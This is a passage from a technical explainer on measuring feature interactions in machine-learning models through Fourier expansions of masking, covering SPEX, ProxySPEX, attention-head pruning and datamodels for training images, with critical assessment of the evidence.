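$$x_1+x_2+x_3=\tfrac32+\tfrac12s_1+\tfrac12s_2+\tfrac12s_3 .$$

The single-unit coefficients are identical too, and the interaction appears as a separate pair term.

If each mask keeps each unit independently with probability ½, the terms are uncorrelated, so the squared coefficients (apart from the constant) add up to the variance of the output. For the first function the variance is 1, and the three single-unit terms account for ¾ of it. The best additive fit therefore has an *R*² of 0.75, and adding the pair term raises it to 1. The main measure of success for the methods below is the *R*² on new random masks, called *faithfulness*.

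A pair's coefficient is a quarter of its average second difference, with all contexts weighted equally. With many units, nearly all contexts have about half the units missing. For a review of 400 words, 99.7% of random masks keep between 170 and 230 words. High faithfulness therefore means that the fit predicts the model's output on half-masked reviews, but the model may treat the intact review differently.

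There are 2ⁿ coefficients, so the fit needs some assumptions. A function is *sparse* if nearly all its coefficients are close to zero, and *low-degree* if the large ones involve only a few units. With 100 units, considering only groups of at most five still leaves about 79 million coefficients, but sparsity means only a small number of them are large.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) tests sparsity and reports that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce a language model's outputs on all masked versions of an input. Even 3% can be many terms. With ten units it is about 31, three times as many as an additive fit uses, and with 20 units it is about 31,000.

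### SPEX: masks designed like an error-correcting code

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds the large coefficients without listing all the candidates. Its masks follow a pattern that sorts the coefficients into 256 bins and reveals only each bin's total. Because large coefficients are rare, many bins contain just one large coefficient.

To find which group a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX runs the same masks again with certain units flipped between present and masked. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped units. Flipping unit 2, for example, reverses the term ½*s₂s₃* but not ½*s₁*. For 1,000 units, flipping one at a time would take 1,000 repeats. SPEX needs about 50 because it chooses which units to flip using an error-correcting code, the kind of code that recovers a message sent over a noisy channel. It then subtracts the coefficients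 it has found and repeats the process, since the subtraction may leave only one large coefficient in some other bin.

With the paper's settings, this takes about 26,000 model runs for 100 units and 38,000 for 1,000. The number of runs grows slowly with the number of units, but it is large even for short inputs.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews and two question-answering datasets. On short inputs, it was about as faithful as the best indices that list every interaction, such as Faith-Banzhaf, a relative of Faith-Shap. On inputs too long for those indices, it was up to 20% more faithful than additive methods. In HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, people have marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than third-order versions of Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, whatever the number of masks.

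The most direct check of a single interaction is a modified trolley problem in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), where the trolley is heading *away* from the five people. GPT-4o mini got the question wrong 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with words like "tram" hardly changed the answer. SPEX found an interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This is good evidence because substituting synonyms is a different intervention from the masking that produced the scores. However, it is only one prompt, and replacing just "pulling" and "lever" would be a useful comparison.

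### ProxySPEX: reading interactions from a stand-in model

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model runs by about a factor of ten. Their method has four steps:

1. Mask random subsets of the units and record the model's output for each.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the output from the mask.
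3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in their tests.
4. If it improves predictions on held-out masks, re-estimate the retained coefficients by regression on the recorded outputs.

The third step is simple because a tree's coefficients can be computed from those of its branches. Suppose a tree splits on unit *i*, and a group *T* has coefficients *a* and *b* in the two branches. In the whole tree, *T* then has the coefficient (*a* + *b*)/2, and *T* with unit *i* added has (*a* − *b*)/2, up to a sign convention. Repeating this from the leaves upward gives all the coefficients.

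The method assumes that interactions are *hierarchical*, meaning that when a group of units has a large interaction coefficient, smaller groups of the same units also have large coefficients. Butler and colleagues tested this on 20 samples each from a movie-review task and an image-caption task. When they removed one unit at a time from the groups with the largest coefficients, the smaller group was also among those with the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time.

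This result is partly a consequence of the Fourier expansion. The AND gate *x₁x₂x₃* has eight coefficients, one for each subset of its units, all equal to ⅛. It passes the test perfectly, although no unit has any effect alone. OR gates pass in the same way. So the test shows that the models contain few interactions without lower-order coefficients, but it doesn't show that interacting words also matter separately.

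Trees need those lower-order coefficients because they choose their splits greedily. For the AND gate, the average output is ¼ when *x₁* is present and 0 when it is masked, so splitting on *x₁* immediately improves the prediction. The function from *Dimensions of Power* whose Shapley values are all zero breaks this. Its expansion is

$$\tfrac14\bigl(1-s_1s_2-s_1s_3+s_2s_3\bigr).$$

There are three pair terms and no single-unit terms. The average output is ¼ whether or not any particular unit is present, so no first split improves a tree's predictions. With only three units, the tree would still find the pattern after an arbitrary first split, but among hundreds of units it probably wouldn't.

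Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness with a synthetic function made of ten random interactions among exactly five units each, on which the trees did poorly. When they added terms for all the smaller groups, the trees did far better than random forests, neural networks or an additive fit. SPEX doesn't rely on the hierarchy, so it may be the better choice if one suspects interactions without these smaller terms and has enough compute for the extra runs.

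### Words, sentences and image patches

The main experiments used four datasets:

- 20 movie reviews of 256 to 512 words
- 50 HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences
- 50 reading-comprehension examples of 256 to 512 words
- 50 images with captions, divided into 60 to 85 patches and words

The models were DistilBERT for the reviews, CLIP for the images and Llama models for the questions (the main text and the appendix list different ones). The number of masks was 2, 4, 6 or 8 times *n* log₂ *n*, which is about 7,000 to 28,000 for a 400-word review.

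The additive baseline was the LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero. This is a fairly strong baseline, since Shapley values had a negative *R*² on such data, which is worse than always predicting the average output. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO on average, depending on the number of masks. Adding more masks eventually stopped improving the LASSO, as we would expect if its remaining error came from interactions.

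A removal test gives evidence about the intact input. In this test, each method chose a fixed number of units to mask, and masking ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than masking the LASSO's. SPEX usually did worse than the LASSO because it had too few masks. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness in about a third of SPEX's computing time on the reviews and a fifth on the images.

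Trees never copy the model perfectly, so some error remains however many masks one uses. To address this, *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, by three of the same researchers, uses ProxySPEX only to choose the interactions, then fits them in a regression that becomes exact once it includes every mask. On eight benchmarks, with about 100 masks per unit, this method had an average rank of 1.5 among 11 estimators of Shapley values, compared with 5.0 for trees alone. Thies and colleagues criticize the third step of ProxySPEX. The number of coefficients can quadruple with each level of tree depth, and discarding most of them loses accuracy, so ProxySHAP calculates the interaction scores directly from the leaves.

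### Attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered multiple-choice questions about US history. They studied three groups of layers separately (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 attention heads. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random subsets of heads and measured the model's accuracy on 120 questions. They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned model on the other 111 questions.

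Pruning heads with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than pruning with the LASSO at every reported level, and also beat the best of 5,000 random choices. In some cases the pruned model did better than the full one. This comparison tests the fitted function as a whole on new questions, but not any particular interaction between heads. The test set is small, so each question counts for 0.9 percentage points of accuracy.

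The heads contributed mostly independently in the early layers, but interactions mattered more in later layers. Most of these were between heads in the same layer. Such heads run in parallel and don't receive each other's outputs, so their interactions must arise in later computation.

Part of the within-layer effect may come from the masking procedure. Butler and colleagues compensated for the missing heads by multiplying each layer's remaining output by 32 divided by the number of heads kept. If 16 heads are kept, removing one raises this factor from 2 to 2.13, so each remaining head in that layer contributes 7% more. Heads in the same layer would therefore interact even if the rest of the model were linear. The rescaling was the same at all depths, so it doesn't readily explain why interactions grew in later layers.

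Other researchers found that additive scores were enough for a simpler task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal most damages its performance on school mathematics. An additive method searching all 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations did about as well as ProxySPEX searching 96 heads with 500. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original number of evaluations, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it would do with more. But if a few heads have large individual effects, a researcher who only wants to find them can probably ignore interactions.

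### Training images

For training data, a mask is a choice of which examples to train on. Butler and colleagues reused 300,000 models that Ilyas and colleagues had trained on random halves of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. The output was the *margin*, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. They fitted ProxySPEX separately for each of 60 test images and identified the strongest interactions.

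Some groups of training images were *redundant*, meaning their combined influence was less than the sum of their separate effects. These were often near-duplicates or images with similar shapes, such as several dogs whose silhouettes resembled a horse in the test set. Other groups were *synergistic*, with a combined influence greater than that sum, and often included images from different classes. For a test image of a car, one synergistic group contained a sports car and two trucks that shared some of its visual features.

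The cross terms of Heo and colleagues showed a similar pattern. But Butler and colleagues judged the interactions by looking at the images. They didn't retrain models without the selected groups, and they give no comparison with an additive fit in this setting. The 50,000 images form 1.25 billion pairs, so some will appear to interact by chance. Butler and colleagues also acknowledge that their rule for finding synergy is a heuristic, and that one of the "synergistic" groups for a frog contained redundant images of birds.

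### How much of a prediction is linear in the training set?

Ilyas and colleagues had used their models to fit *linear datamodels*, which predict the margin on a test image surprisingly well by adding one number for each training image present. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, used the Fourier expansion to explain what such a fit captures. Without regularization, the best number for each training image is the image's average effect over random training sets, which is its first-order Fourier coefficient up to a constant factor. The remaining squared error is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of order two and above.

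They also showed how to measure this error without fitting a datamodel. Draw a random training set, then make a second one by leaving each image's status unchanged with probability ρ and drawing it again otherwise. Train a model on each set and multiply the two outputs. The average product is

$$h(\rho)=B_0+B_1\rho+B_2\rho^2+\cdots ,$$

where *Bₖ* is the sum of the squared coefficients of order *k*. Measurements at small values of ρ give *B₀* and *B₁*, and *h*(1) gives the total, so subtraction gives the interactions. The number of models needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of training images.

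Saunshi and colleagues did this for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using 36,000 models trained on random halves of 10,000 images. For almost half of the test images, interactions made up less than 10% of the total.

This is weaker evidence for additivity than it seems, because the total includes *B₀*, the square of the average output. For *x₁* + 2*x₂x₃*, interactions are 12.5% of the total but 25% of the variance. For 10 + *s₂s₃*, they are about 1% of the total, although an additive fit explains none of the variation. A test image that models classify confidently has a large average margin, so interactions are a small percentage of its total even if they cause most of the changes in its margin. This may also be why the linear fit appeared worst for images near the boundary between classes, where the average margin is close to zero.

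Whether effects add up also depends on the choice of output. Suppose ten similar training images each add 1 to the log-odds of the correct label, for a total of 10. Removing one image lowers the probability of that label by 0.00008, so the ten individual effects add up to 0.0008, but removing all ten images lowers the probability by 0.5. In log-odds, each image has an effect of 1 and the group has an effect of 10, so there is no interaction. Saunshi and colleagues prove a similar result for a threshold function, where a group's effect on the probability can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size. They suggest this is one reason datamodels fitted to margins work well. The experiment on attention heads used accuracy, which can't rise above 100%, so some of the interactions there may also depend on the choice of output.

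### What a mask costs in each setting

The same procedure requires very different amounts of computation for the three kinds of unit.

| Setting | Units | Masks | Work for each mask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 400-word review | 400 | 7,000–28,000 | One forward pass | 7,000–28,000 forward passes |
| Heads in three layers | 96 | 5,000 | Answering 120 questions | 600,000 answers (about 2.5 hours on one GPU) |
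| CIFAR-10 training images | 50,000 | 300,000 | One training run | 300,000 training runs |

Masking words can take less computation than calculating second derivatives. Integrated Hessians would need about 102,000 Hessian-vector products for the same review with the 256 path points that Janizek and colleagues used for DistilBERT. Masking attention heads, however, takes far more computation than attribution patching.

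Saunshi and colleagues trained models on 5,000 images in about 30 seconds each. At that speed, 300,000 runs would take 2,500 GPU-hours, and the actual runs used five times as many images. The number of masks was also small for so many units, at 0.4 times *n* log₂ *n* compared with 2 to 8 times in the text experiments, so the fitted interactions are probably less reliable. However, one set of trained models can explain predictions on any number of test images, while each review needs its own masks.

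Scoring whole datasets instead of single examples reduces the number of units. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) does this and adds interaction terms to the linear datamodel. With ten datasets, 1,024 training runs would cover every combination. For more datasets, the paper considers low tensor rank as an alternative to low degree. For example, the product *x₁x₂*⋯*x₁₀* has 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size, so its Fourier expansion is neither sparse nor low-degree. But its tensor rank is one, because it is a single product of ten factors that each depend on one dataset.
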